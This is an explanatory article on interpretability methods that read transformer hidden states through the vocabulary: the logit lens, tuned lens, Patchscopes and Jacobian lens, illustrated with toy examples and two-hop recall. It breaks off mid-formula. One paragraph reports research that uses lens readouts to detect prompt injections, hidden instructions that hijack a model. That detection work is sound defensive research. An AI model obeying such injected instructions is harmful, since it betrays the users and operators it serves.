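# Reading transformer hidden states through the output vocabulary: the logit lens and what it shows about factual and multi-hop recall

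## What does it mean to read a hidden state as words?

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, its last operation turns a long list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens is a technique that applies this operation early, to the model's intermediate lists of numbers, and describes each list by its highest-scoring tokens. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, using OpenAI's GPT-2. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour, and researchers in that field have since built several corrected versions. They have used the original and corrected versions to study how models recall memorised phrases and single facts, and how models answer questions that require combining two facts.

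### From a token to a prediction

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. A decent model continues the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". It first splits the prompt into tokens, and models differ in how they do this. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

For the last token, "in", the model looks up a vector in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In the largest GPT-2, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position, while many newer models handle position elsewhere. The result passes through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2, and each layer adds two vectors to it.

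The first addition comes from attention. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head takes a weighted mix of information from the current position and the ones before it, never from later ones. This is how the vector at "in" can come to hold anything about the Eiffel Tower. The feed-forward layer then works on the one position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole step, leaving normalisation aside, as

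h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + attention output + feed-forward output

where h_ℓ is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for one position after layer ℓ. The hidden state after any layer is therefore the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out a consequence: information stays in the sum unless some later layer removes it by adding its negative.

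After the last layer, a final normalisation brings the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix, W_U, has one row per vocabulary token, and the dot product of the vector with each row gives that token's score, or logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The model does this at every position, so it also predicts what follows "Eiffel" and what follows "Tower", but only the prediction at the last position is used to choose the next token.

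### The lens and what it reports

The logit lens applies those closing steps to a hidden state h from an earlier layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives the exact form:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's own final normalisation. The method requires no training and adds no parameters. Hugging Face's *J-Space* equivalently describes the readout as the prediction the model would make if no later layer updated the hidden state. That prediction comes from a shortened version of the model, which was not itself trained, rather than from the full model.

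A readout of a large model is a list of tens of thousands of numbers, so people report a summary. Often they give just the top token at each layer and position, arranged in a grid. They may also pick a token of interest and report its probability or its rank by score, which some authors count from zero and others from one. Another option is to compare the whole distribution with the model's final one, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ. These summaries can give quite different impressions. There is a top token even when the distribution is nearly flat, and a token can rank third with hardly any probability.

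### A worked example with three words

Suppose a model has two dimensions and a vocabulary of three words, and the rows of its unembedding matrix are (2, 0) for "France", (0, 2) for "Paris" and (1, 1) for "the". If the hidden state after some middle layer is (2, 0.5), then, ignoring normalisation for now, the logit for "France" is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0.5 = 4. The logits for "Paris" and "the" are 1 and 2.5. Softmax gives "France" a probability of 54.6 / 69.5, or about 79%, with most of the rest on "the".

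A later layer adds the vector (−1, 2). The state becomes (1, 2.5), the logits become 2, 5 and 3.5, and Paris has the highest probability, about 79%.

| Vector | France | Paris | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier state (2, 0.5) | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Added vector (−1, 2) | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Later state (1, 2.5) | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

Paris has moved from third to first. The KL divergence between the final distribution and the readout has fallen from 2.24 at the earlier layer to zero.

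The middle row is the added vector's own readout. The vector lowers the logit for France by 2 and raises the logit for Paris by 4. Each column adds up because a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. (Probabilities do not add this way. Softmax on the middle row alone would put Paris at 95%.) One can therefore split any final logit into shares for the embedding, each attention head and each feed-forward layer. This is called direct logit attribution, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as an extension of the logit lens. The paper also splits each head's share by the earlier token the head drew its information from. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the method often attributes most of the correct token's gain on factual questions to a single layer.

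*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measures how attention and feed-forward layers change a word's logit when the prompt tells the model to avoid that word. On the prompts with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, attention at layer 27 subtracted 1.2 from the word's logit when the model obeyed, while the feed-forward layer added 9.7. When the model failed, attention subtracted 0.8 and the feed-forward layer added 12.4. At layer 27, then, most of the difference between obeying and failing came from the feed-forward layer, and attention opposed the word only weakly in both cases.

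Normalisation complicates the sums a little. GPT-2's version subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division can't be folded in this way because the divisor depends on the vector.

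A simpler variant, which only divides the state by its root mean square, shows the effect on the toy model. The root mean square is 1.46 for the earlier state and 1.90 for the later one. Before division, France leads the first readout and Paris leads the second, both with 79%. After division, France has 67% and Paris has 60%. The order of the words stays the same within each readout because every logit is divided by the same positive number, though unequal gains could change it.

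Direct logit attribution must divide every share by the same scale, or the shares will not add up to the final logit. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) follows the usual practice of using the final state's scale. In the toy model, the earlier state then contributes 4 / 1.90 = 2.10 to France's logit. The logit lens gives 2.74 there because it divides by the earlier state's own scale, 1.46. The difference between consecutive layers' lens readouts is therefore only a rough guide to what the later layer contributed.

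### What GPT-2 looked like in 2020

In the original post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 over a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and read out each layer in turn. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, words of the right grammatical kind or register, and then better ones. The model's uncertainty had usually shrunk a good deal by the middle layers. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the readout passed through "oreceptor" before settling on "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and later a comma, though the correct token was "billion". The readouts therefore converge on what the model will predict, whether or not that is right. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) did the same with a 12-layer GPT-2 and also found early guesses that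 were plausible but mostly wrong.

The lens may not work on earlier layers because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* observes, only the last layers have to line up with W_U. The toy model could store its earlier state with the two coordinates swapped, as (0.5, 2), and have the next layer swap them back. Its output would be the same, but the lens would show Paris instead of France. The 2020 post suggests two reasons why such rearrangements are mostly absent from GPT-2. Each layer adds to its input, so the easy default is to leave things in place, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work, and the plain readout does fail in some layers and some models.

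GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the readout of a raw embedding is very nearly the input token itself. After the first layer, however, the distribution was already closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input. This puzzled nostalgebraist, because one would expect the readout to shift gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output.

Two readers suggested measuring KL divergence from the input's side, since it is not symmetric and the picture might change. The jump after the first layer remained but was far smaller, and input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of some fifty thousand. "Vanished" here means that the token was no longer among the top-ranked tokens.

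A model sometimes has to repeat a word from its input, even after the input seems to have disappeared from the hidden state. The post tested this with a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and then begins it again. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. At the first "plasma", the token had kept an unusually good rank through the layers, and nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens for later use. The pieces "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract did not fit that guess.

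Earlier the same year, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers*, had tried essentially the same technique on BERT, which fills in masked words instead of continuing a text, and found the opposite. In most versions of BERT, the output layer could identify more than 80% of the input tokens from nearly every intermediate layer. For example, a film-review sentence read out from a middle layer would come back almost word for word. The contrast makes sense given that BERT is trained to output the token at each position and GPT-2 the next one, though Kao and colleagues left the cause open.

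That suggests part of an answer for GPT-2. Elhage and colleagues consider the path on which an embedding skips every layer and goes straight to the unembedding matrix. When the embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, this path can supply simple statistics about word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one shared matrix it cannot, because the scores are symmetric, so "Barack" after "Obama" would score as high as "Obama" after "Barack". The path mostly favours repeating the current word, which is nearly always a bad prediction. Some layer has to cancel that, and the first layer is the earliest that can. It is less clear why this should happen so abruptly. One reader of the post thought the jump natural, since the embedding reflects a single token and the first layer brings in all the preceding ones.

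When the input disappears from the readout, it stays in the hidden state in some form that the unembedding matrix does not turn into the same word. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for almost every setting of a transformer's weights, two different prompts never produce the same hidden state at the last token. GPT-2 meets the proof's conditions, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes. Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that takes one layer's hidden states at every position and rebuilds the prompt from left to right, trying candidates for each token until the model produces a matching state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small. The hidden state has plenty of room to keep the input, since embeddings and unembeddings occupied a fairly small fraction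 of the available dimensions in the larger models that Elhage and colleagues examined.

### Decodable and used

Much of the later interest in these readouts comes from two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts. Answering "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" requires getting from champagne to France and from France to Paris. France is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. Another common example is "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", where the bridge is the spider. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* reports that the model Qwen answers this correctly without writing out intermediate reasoning. If there is a middle step, it happens in the hidden states, so a readout is a natural way to look for it.

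The toy model's readout is France at the earlier layer, then Paris. This does not establish that the model worked out the country and used it to find the capital, because two different versions of the later layer would give the same readouts. Version A adds (−1, 2) to any state. Version B adds (−0.5, 1) multiplied by the state's first coordinate, the one that scores for France. On the state (2, 0.5) both add (−1, 2), so every readout is identical.

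Setting the first coordinate to zero before the later layer runs tells the two versions apart. The logit for Paris stays at 5 in version A but drops to 1 in version B, because the later layer no longer adds anything to it. France can be read from the hidden state in both versions, but the later layer uses it only in version B.

Direct logit attribution would also have missed the difference. Paris's row in the unembedding matrix is (0, 2), so the first coordinate contributes nothing directly to Paris's logit, even in version B, where removing it lowers that logit by 4. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks this kind of gap as the method's worst error for heads in early layers. If a head's output favours the answer only after a later feed-forward layer transforms it, a linear readout before that layer cannot detect the connection.

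The literature therefore distinguishes between information that is decodable from a hidden state and information that the model uses. Information is decodable if some stated method can recover it, whether or not the model does anything with it. It is used if changing it changes what the model later computes. Barez and colleagues treat logit-lens readouts as evidence of decodability, not use, and note that a hidden state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes vocabulary readouts as correlational evidence.

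The stated method matters because a decoder can make connections that the model has not made. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last token's hidden state identifies the whole prompt, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could recover anything that follows from the prompt, including "France" from a model that had never connected champagne with France. A logit-lens readout is more informative because it has no trained parts, so "France" has to be encoded roughly in the form that the model's own output step reads. The readout still shows only what can be recovered from the hidden state.

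Lincroft and colleagues' tool shows both kinds of evidence, decoding and intervention, on one screen. Decoding the layer-20 state at "Tower", from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks France first and Paris third. If the user then drags this state into a second run, on a prompt that asks which city the Colosseum is in, the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". The state therefore carried enough information to produce the new answer. But the transplant moved the entire vector, which contains much more than France, so the result doesn't show that France was the part that mattered. Testing the role of the bridge entity, France, would require changing only that part of the vector.

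## Why does the plain readout fail in some layers and some models?

The logit lens leaves out every layer above the one it reads. If F_j is the vector that a later layer j adds to the hidden state h_ℓ, the model's own output is

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + F_ℓ₊₁ + … + F_L))

where L is the last layer. The logit lens sets all the F terms to zero. This works well if the hidden state already has the format of the final one and the later layers only adjust it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, checked several families of open models and found that the plain readout works reasonably for GPT-2 but poorly for others. They then built a trained correction, the tuned lens.

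### Gradual refinement

Belrose and colleagues looked for direct evidence that layers refine a prediction step by step. For Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, they computed the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the hidden state. The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so a layer that adds a vector pointing the other way should reduce the error slightly. At every layer, the added vector pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. They also removed layers one at a time. Only the first was essential, and removing any other barely changed the error, which suggests that neighbouring layers use much the same format.

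However, the alignment with the gradient was weak, with a cosine that never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value (1 would be perfect alignment). That is far more than chance would give in a space of over eight million dimensions (the hidden states of a whole sequence), but most of what a layer adds could still serve some other purpose. Training also doesn't require a readable middle layer, since the toy model gave the same output with its coordinates swapped.

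### Where the readout breaks down

In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from EleutherAI. Keeping the model's last layer in the readout helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues ran GPT-Neo-2.7B on the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the logit lens gave no interpretable prediction before layer 21.

The readout failed differently in BLOOM, a multilingual model, and in the smallest of Meta's OPT models. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the input token itself. In GPT-2, by contrast, the input token disappears from the top of the readout after one layer, so the readout can show mostly guesses at the next word.

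Even a plausible readout can be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution over a large sample of text and compared it with the average of the model's final distribution. The two should agree if the lens's errors cancel out on average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers, so the lens understated the probability of the tokens the model produces by a factor of 16 to 32, in the geometric mean. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias as large as GPT-Neo's, a token may rise through the layers because the lens always underrates it early on, rather than because it is gaining support from the prompt.

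The likely cause is representational drift, Belrose and colleagues' term for the same information taking different forms at different depths. They measured it with covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate of the hidden state varies across tokens and which coordinates vary together. In Pythia 12B, these matrices differed more between layers that were further apart, and in many models the last layer changed them sharply. A few coordinates also had enormous variance, and these coordinates differed between layers. Two of them appeared at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominated the covariance from there on. Such outliers can distort a readout because the final normalisation divides by the overall size of the vector, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others.

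### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects these problems in two steps. The omitted F terms do not average to zero, so setting them to zero gives the unembedding matrix a kind of vector that it never normally receives. The first step is to add a constant vector b_ℓ in their place. The second is to multiply the hidden state by a matrix M_ℓ, which can rotate, stretch or mix coordinates to undo the drift. The readout becomes

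softmax(W_U norm(M_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

with a separate M and b for each layer. Setting M to the identity matrix and b to zero gives back the logit lens, and training starts from there.

Training runs text through the model and adjusts M and b to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's. The model stays frozen, including its final normalisation and unembedding matrix. The target is the model's own output, so the text needs no labels. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and could fit all the layers of a model in under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. They also tried learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but this took longer and often gave worse predictions.

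The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens. It also had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token, at every layer of the Pythia models and of the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. A lens trained for one layer usually worked on a neighbouring layer with little loss, and the loss was smaller when the two layers' covariance matrices were more alike (a rank correlation of −0.78). This supports the idea that the lens's learned matrix corrects drift between layers.

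The tuned lens's gains carried over to a practical test. Belrose and colleagues tried to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that hijack a model. They recorded how the readout's probabilities for each possible answer changed from layer to layer, and trained a detector on normal prompts only. Its score is the chance that it rates a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. On the science questions of SciQ, it did slightly worse with the tuned lens, scoring 0.64 against 0.70. A simpler detector that used one middle layer's hidden states, with no vocabulary readout, did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks. The test shows that the tuned lens loses less information than the logit lens, but not that detecting the attacks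 requires a vocabulary readout.

Lower KL divergence does not always mean more intelligible words either. *LatentLens* (2026) compares the methods on models in which an image encoder feeds vectors into a language model alongside the text. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readouts by 1.8 percentage points for one pair of models and lowered it for the other three pairs.

### Do the lens and the model depend on the same directions?

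A trained readout might pick up patterns that the model doesn't use. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the hidden state whose removal changes the tuned lens's output the most. They removed a direction by replacing the component along it with its average value, because setting it to zero could produce an abnormal state. They then looked for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They also removed each direction from the model's own hidden states and measured how much the model's final output changed.

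At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little on the model. A second test, in Pythia 160M, compared how the two outputs changed when the values along the ten most influential directions were replaced with values from an unrelated text. The changes were only somewhat more similar than with the logit lens, and the match was better in later layers.

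This is good evidence that the tuned lens does not rely on irrelevant features. It is weaker evidence that the word the lens shows describes the hidden state, because a lens that perfectly imitated all the remaining layers would also pass the same test.

### The cost of training on the final output

The earlier toy model shows how this could happen. Its earlier state, (2, 0.5), read as "France", and its later state, (1, 2.5), read as "Paris". In version A, the later layer always adds (−1, 2), so a tuned lens can leave M as the identity and set b to (−1, 2). In version B, the later layer adds (−0.5, 1) multiplied by the first coordinate, so b can be zero and M can have the rows (0.5, 0) and (1, 1), which also turns (2, 0.5) into (1, 2.5). In both versions, the lens matches the final output exactly and shows "Paris" instead of "France" at the earlier layer.

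Belrose and colleagues argue that training on the model's output, instead of on correct answers, does not reward the lens for learning anything the model has not learned. This is true of the model as a whole, but the lens can still learn what the later layers usually do with a state and output the result. The *Tuned Lens* documentation describes the readout as the best prediction one can make from the state. That prediction is useful for measuring how early the answer becomes predictable, but finding an intermediate step, such as the bridge entity in a two-hop question, requires a description of the state before the later layers have acted on it.

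A tuned lens uses one matrix and one vector, so it can only partly imitate the model's layers, which are not linear. How much it skips past intermediate representations has to be measured. Researchers who developed the Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained map with an average of the later layers' effects, observed tuned lenses skipping in this way.

### Larger models, attention and feed-forward layers

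Trained lenses can also take a lot of memory and compute. M has d² entries for a hidden state of d numbers, so a set covering the residual stream of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would need 33.8 billion parameters. Lenses for separate components take even more resources. *Attention Lens* (2023) describes training one lens for each of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2, at about 1,200 GPU hours for every 12 lenses. The paper also suggests training lenses for relevance to the model's input, though the ones it describes were trained on the model's prediction.

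*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniLens, a lens that takes less memory to train. It restricts M to the identity plus a product of two thin matrices, d by r and r by d. With r at 64, the 405-billion-parameter model needs 266 million lens parameters. OmniLens also avoids scoring the whole vocabulary at once during training. The version that uses the least memory compares the lens with the model only on the model's few hundred most probable tokens. On GPT-2 Small, this cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes, but the lens fit poorly in early layers. A second version adds a random sample of the remaining tokens, weighted so that the estimate is right on average. It needs about 8 gigabytes and recovers most of the early-layer fit.

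With these savings, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, six per layer plus two. They trained these on the residual stream and on the inputs and outputs of attention and feed-forward layers. They ran only eight training steps for the 405-billion-parameter model, which showed that the procedure runs but did not produce a usable lens.

In the OmniLens tests on GPT-2 Small, the top word in an early layer also depended partly on how the lens was fitted. At r = 384, the OmniLens map has as many parameters as a full tuned lens, and the two fit the model's output about equally well, with average KL divergences of 0.539 and 0.543. But they agreed on the top token only 79% of the time, averaged over the layers. At r = 64, agreement was 89% at the last layer and 57% at the first. Two full tuned lenses from separate training runs might disagree nearly as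 often.

A lens on an attention or feed-forward output needs particular care because it is trained to predict the model's final distribution from that one vector, rather than to measure what the vector adds to each logit. Pettyjohn and colleagues used such lenses to look for toxic words in a model with 8 billion parameters, then edited the same places to make its text less toxic. Feed-forward outputs showed the least toxicity through the lens, but editing them reduced toxicity the most. Across the six kinds of location, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.43, so the lens was a poor guide to where an edit would work.

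### Letting the model describe the state

Patchscopes, from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, needs no trained map when one model does all the work. It lets the model's own layers translate the hidden state into text. To find out what the model holds at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", for example, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on that phrase and save the hidden state at the last token after a chosen layer.
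2. Write a second prompt, the target prompt, that invites a description. Theirs gives three sample entries, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ends with a bare "x".
3. Run the model on the target prompt up to a chosen layer, and replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue from there and generate text.

If a different model generates the description, a map first converts the saved state to that model's format. The logit lens is the special case in which the state goes straight into the last layer, where the target prompt no longer affects the output.

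Vicuna 13B, a chat model, described the state from the first two layers as a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it described a royal title, and at layer 6 it named Diana and gave her dates. The last token is a piece of "Wales", so the model seems to work backwards through the phrase, taking in more of it at each layer. For "Alexander the Great", it described Great Britain and the Great Depression before Alexander. A logit lens could hardly show this, because it reads each state as a prediction of the next token, while these early states still represent what the phrase refers to.

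Early states are easier to read this way because they can be inserted at an early layer, which takes input in that format, and then processed by many nonlinear layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tested the method on extracting attributes from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Given the state for a company, it produced the chief executive's name 48% of the time, against 5% for a linear classifier trained on the states. It was clearly better on six of twelve such tasks and clearly worse on one. However, the scoring was generous, because an answer counted if it appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of target layer. The classifier was allowed one prediction and often had fewer than 40 training examples.

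The advantage in early layers does not extend to predicting the next token. For that task, Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched hidden states into a prompt that repeats arbitrary tokens. This method beat both lenses from layer 10 upwards in four models, but did no better than the logit lens in earlier layers. Their "tuned lens" was a simpler version, fitted to reproduce the final hidden state instead of the output distribution, so we can't tell from this comparison how the original would have done. They also used patching to repair some failed two-hop answers.

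A single hidden state can yield more than one word. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took GPT-J's state at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in", where the next token is "New", and tested whether it also encoded "York". They moved such states into an unrelated prompt, supplied the next token, and tried to recover the one after it. At best, using middle layers and prompts trained for the purpose, they succeeded about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing from word-pair statistics.

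### Whose words are they?

The target prompt can leak into the description. When patched at layer 7 or later, Vicuna stopped generating descriptions of Paris Hilton and instead generated explanations of "x" as a placeholder for a variable. Patching at layer 7 leaves the original "x" in place in the layers below, where tokens generated afterwards can still attend to it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this is why their descriptions matched Wikipedia best around layer 5 and then got slowly worse.

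The description can also draw on knowledge stored in the model that produces it. When Vicuna turns an early state for "Wales" into "Country in the United Kingdom", the state may have held little more than the word. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows what the remaining layers can get out of a state, and that those layers may add information the state did not contain.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They first gave Llama 3.1 8B the original text and the question, without any hidden states. It answered 64% of the attribute questions, against 38% for Patchscopes. This shows that a model can do well on these questions without access to another model's internals. It does not show that Patchscopes reads states badly, because full text is an easier starting point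 than one vector.

Their stronger test used invented people. They trained one copy of the model on made-up biographies, then used a second copy, without that training, to describe the first copy's hidden states. Patchscopes got none of the people's attributes right. When they reversed the roles, so that only the describing model had been trained on the biographies, Patchscopes scored between 24% and 50%, depending on the attribute. This was about as good as when both models had been trained on them. Some of the correct answers were probably luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and the scoring again accepted an answer from any target layer.

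In most uses, the same model produces the hidden state and then describes it in a second run. Because the model has the same knowledge in both runs, we can't tell from a correct description whether the fact was already in the hidden state or the model retrieved it during the second run.

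## What does the Jacobian lens add?

A tuned lens can skip ahead to the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by using a map that isn't trained. They calculate how a small change in a hidden state would change the model's final hidden states, and average this effect over many texts. The matrix that records such effects is a Jacobian, hence the name Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The authors work at Anthropic and tested the lens mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

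### Calculating the lens

Let h_ℓ,t be the hidden state after layer ℓ at position t, and let h_final,t′ be a final hidden state at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. Their Jacobian, ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, is a square matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes when coordinate j of the earlier state changes slightly. The lens uses the average

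J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

where E stands for the average over positions t, over positions t′ from t onwards, and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens from a corpus that resembles pretraining text. The readout is

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, J_ℓ h_ℓ equals h_ℓ, and the formula becomes the logit lens. Using the logit lens therefore means assuming that the later layers pass on every nudge unchanged.

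Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in neural networks, makes the calculation practical. Gurnee and colleagues pick one coordinate of the final state, sum its values over all positions, and backpropagate from that total. One pass gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer and source position, so a prompt needs as many passes as the hidden state has coordinates. Each pass sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. If all prompts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, this difference changes only the overall scale of J_ℓ, which the final normalisation removes.

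### Derivatives, regressions and averages

In version A of the toy model, the later layer adds the same vector to every state. A small change to the state doesn't change the added vector, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix. The J-lens therefore shows "France" at the earlier layer, as the logit lens does. The tuned lens, which learns the added vector as its constant, shows "Paris".

Something similar happens in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix was practically the identity. Without the constant vector that the tuned lens adds for every input, its readouts were nearly the same as the logit lens's, so its better predictions in those layers came from that vector.

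A regression can also pick up information that reaches the output by another route. Suppose the model has already stored "Paris" at a different position, and a later attention head copies it to the output whenever the text is about France. "France" in this state is then correlated with "Paris" in the output, so a regression will map one to the other. The derivative largely does not reflect this correlation, because a small change to this state doesn't change the stored "Paris".

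Without such effects, the two approaches would be more similar than they look. If hidden states followed a normal distribution and the output depended on nothing else, the average derivative would equal the slope of a least-squares regression, but real models meet neither condition. This equality follows from Stein's lemma, which Gurnee and colleagues use to motivate a related lens for longer words.

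*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request, offers a different intuition, that an infinitesimal nudge is too small to set off further computation, so the lens shows only what the state already contains. For example, thinking slightly more about basketball makes the model slightly more likely to say "basketball", without starting a chain of associations. This is right for computation that starts only when its input crosses a threshold, but a later layer that is already active also responds to small nudges. In version B of the toy model, where the addition depends on the state, the Jacobian is the same matrix that the tuned lens learns, with rows (0.5, 0) and (1, 1), so the J-lens also shows "Paris".

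Averaging over prompts helps in this case. Suppose the later layer follows version B only when the prompt asks for a capital city and otherwise does nothing, and that one prompt in ten asks for a capital. J now has the rows (0.95, 0) and (0.1, 1), and the state becomes (1.9, 0.7). France gets a logit of 3.8 and Paris 1.4, so the lens shows "France" even on a prompt that asks for the capital. If more than half of the prompts asked for capitals, it would show "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues make the broader point that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how the model is using the concept in that prompt.

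A tuned lens also averages over its training texts. But a hidden state often contains hints about the kind of answer to come, and Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens uses these to predict the most likely answer of that kind.

### Effects on later words

Models often recall a fact before the position where they output it. In the review's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model can recall basketball at "Jordan". The logit lens is unlikely to rank "basketball" highly there because it would be an unlikely next word. The J-lens also counts effects at later positions, such as "of", where the model has to produce the word.

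This seems to explain much of the J-lens's advantage in Gurnee and colleagues' own tests. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, when they restricted the Jacobian to a single position, it did only mildly better than the logit lens. The scoring may hide part of the benefit, because it counts a word as found if the word ranks highly at any layer. The logit lens can therefore miss a word in the middle layers and still get credit for finding it in a late one. The review also reports that Gurnee and colleagues do see better readouts from single-position Jacobians in the middle layers.

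### J-space and the coordinate swap

The J-lens gives each vocabulary token a direction in the hidden state. If w_i is token i's row of the unembedding matrix, its J-lens vector is

v_i = J_ℓᵀ w_i

and the dot product of v_i with the hidden state is the token's score before normalisation. There are more tokens than coordinates, and together the vectors can usually build any hidden state at all. To say that a state "contains" certain words, one therefore has to limit how many vectors it may use. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of all sums

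a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_n v_n

in which no coefficient is negative and at most k are above zero, with k usually no more than 25. The J-space component of a hidden state is the nearest point in this set, which they approximate with a search that adds vectors step by step.

In version A of the toy model, the J-lens vectors are the unembedding rows (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). With k at 1, J-space is three rays from the origin. The nearest point in J-space to the state (2, 0.5) is (2, 0), on the ray for France, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.5). With k at 2, combinations of the France and Paris vectors would cover every state with non-negative coordinates, so belonging to J-space would tell us little.

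J-space accounts for only a small part of the variation in hidden states. To estimate how many J-space vectors a state contains, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding them until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. The median was around 25 in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 and close to zero in the first third of the layers. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

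That small part has a large influence on what the model says. In one test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues had separately measured a vector for each item from the model's state when asked about that item, and they split this vector in two. The J-space part held 6–7% of the variance. Replacing this part with another item's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. Some difference is expected, since they built the J-lens from effects on the output. The test shows that the rest of the vector has little effect on the model's answer, even though it holds most of the variance.

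J-lens vectors also make a more precise intervention possible than transplanting a whole hidden state. To exchange word s for word t, Gurnee and colleagues put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The two numbers in c are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together come closest to h. They then swap the numbers, which the formula writes as σ(c), and update the state:

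h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

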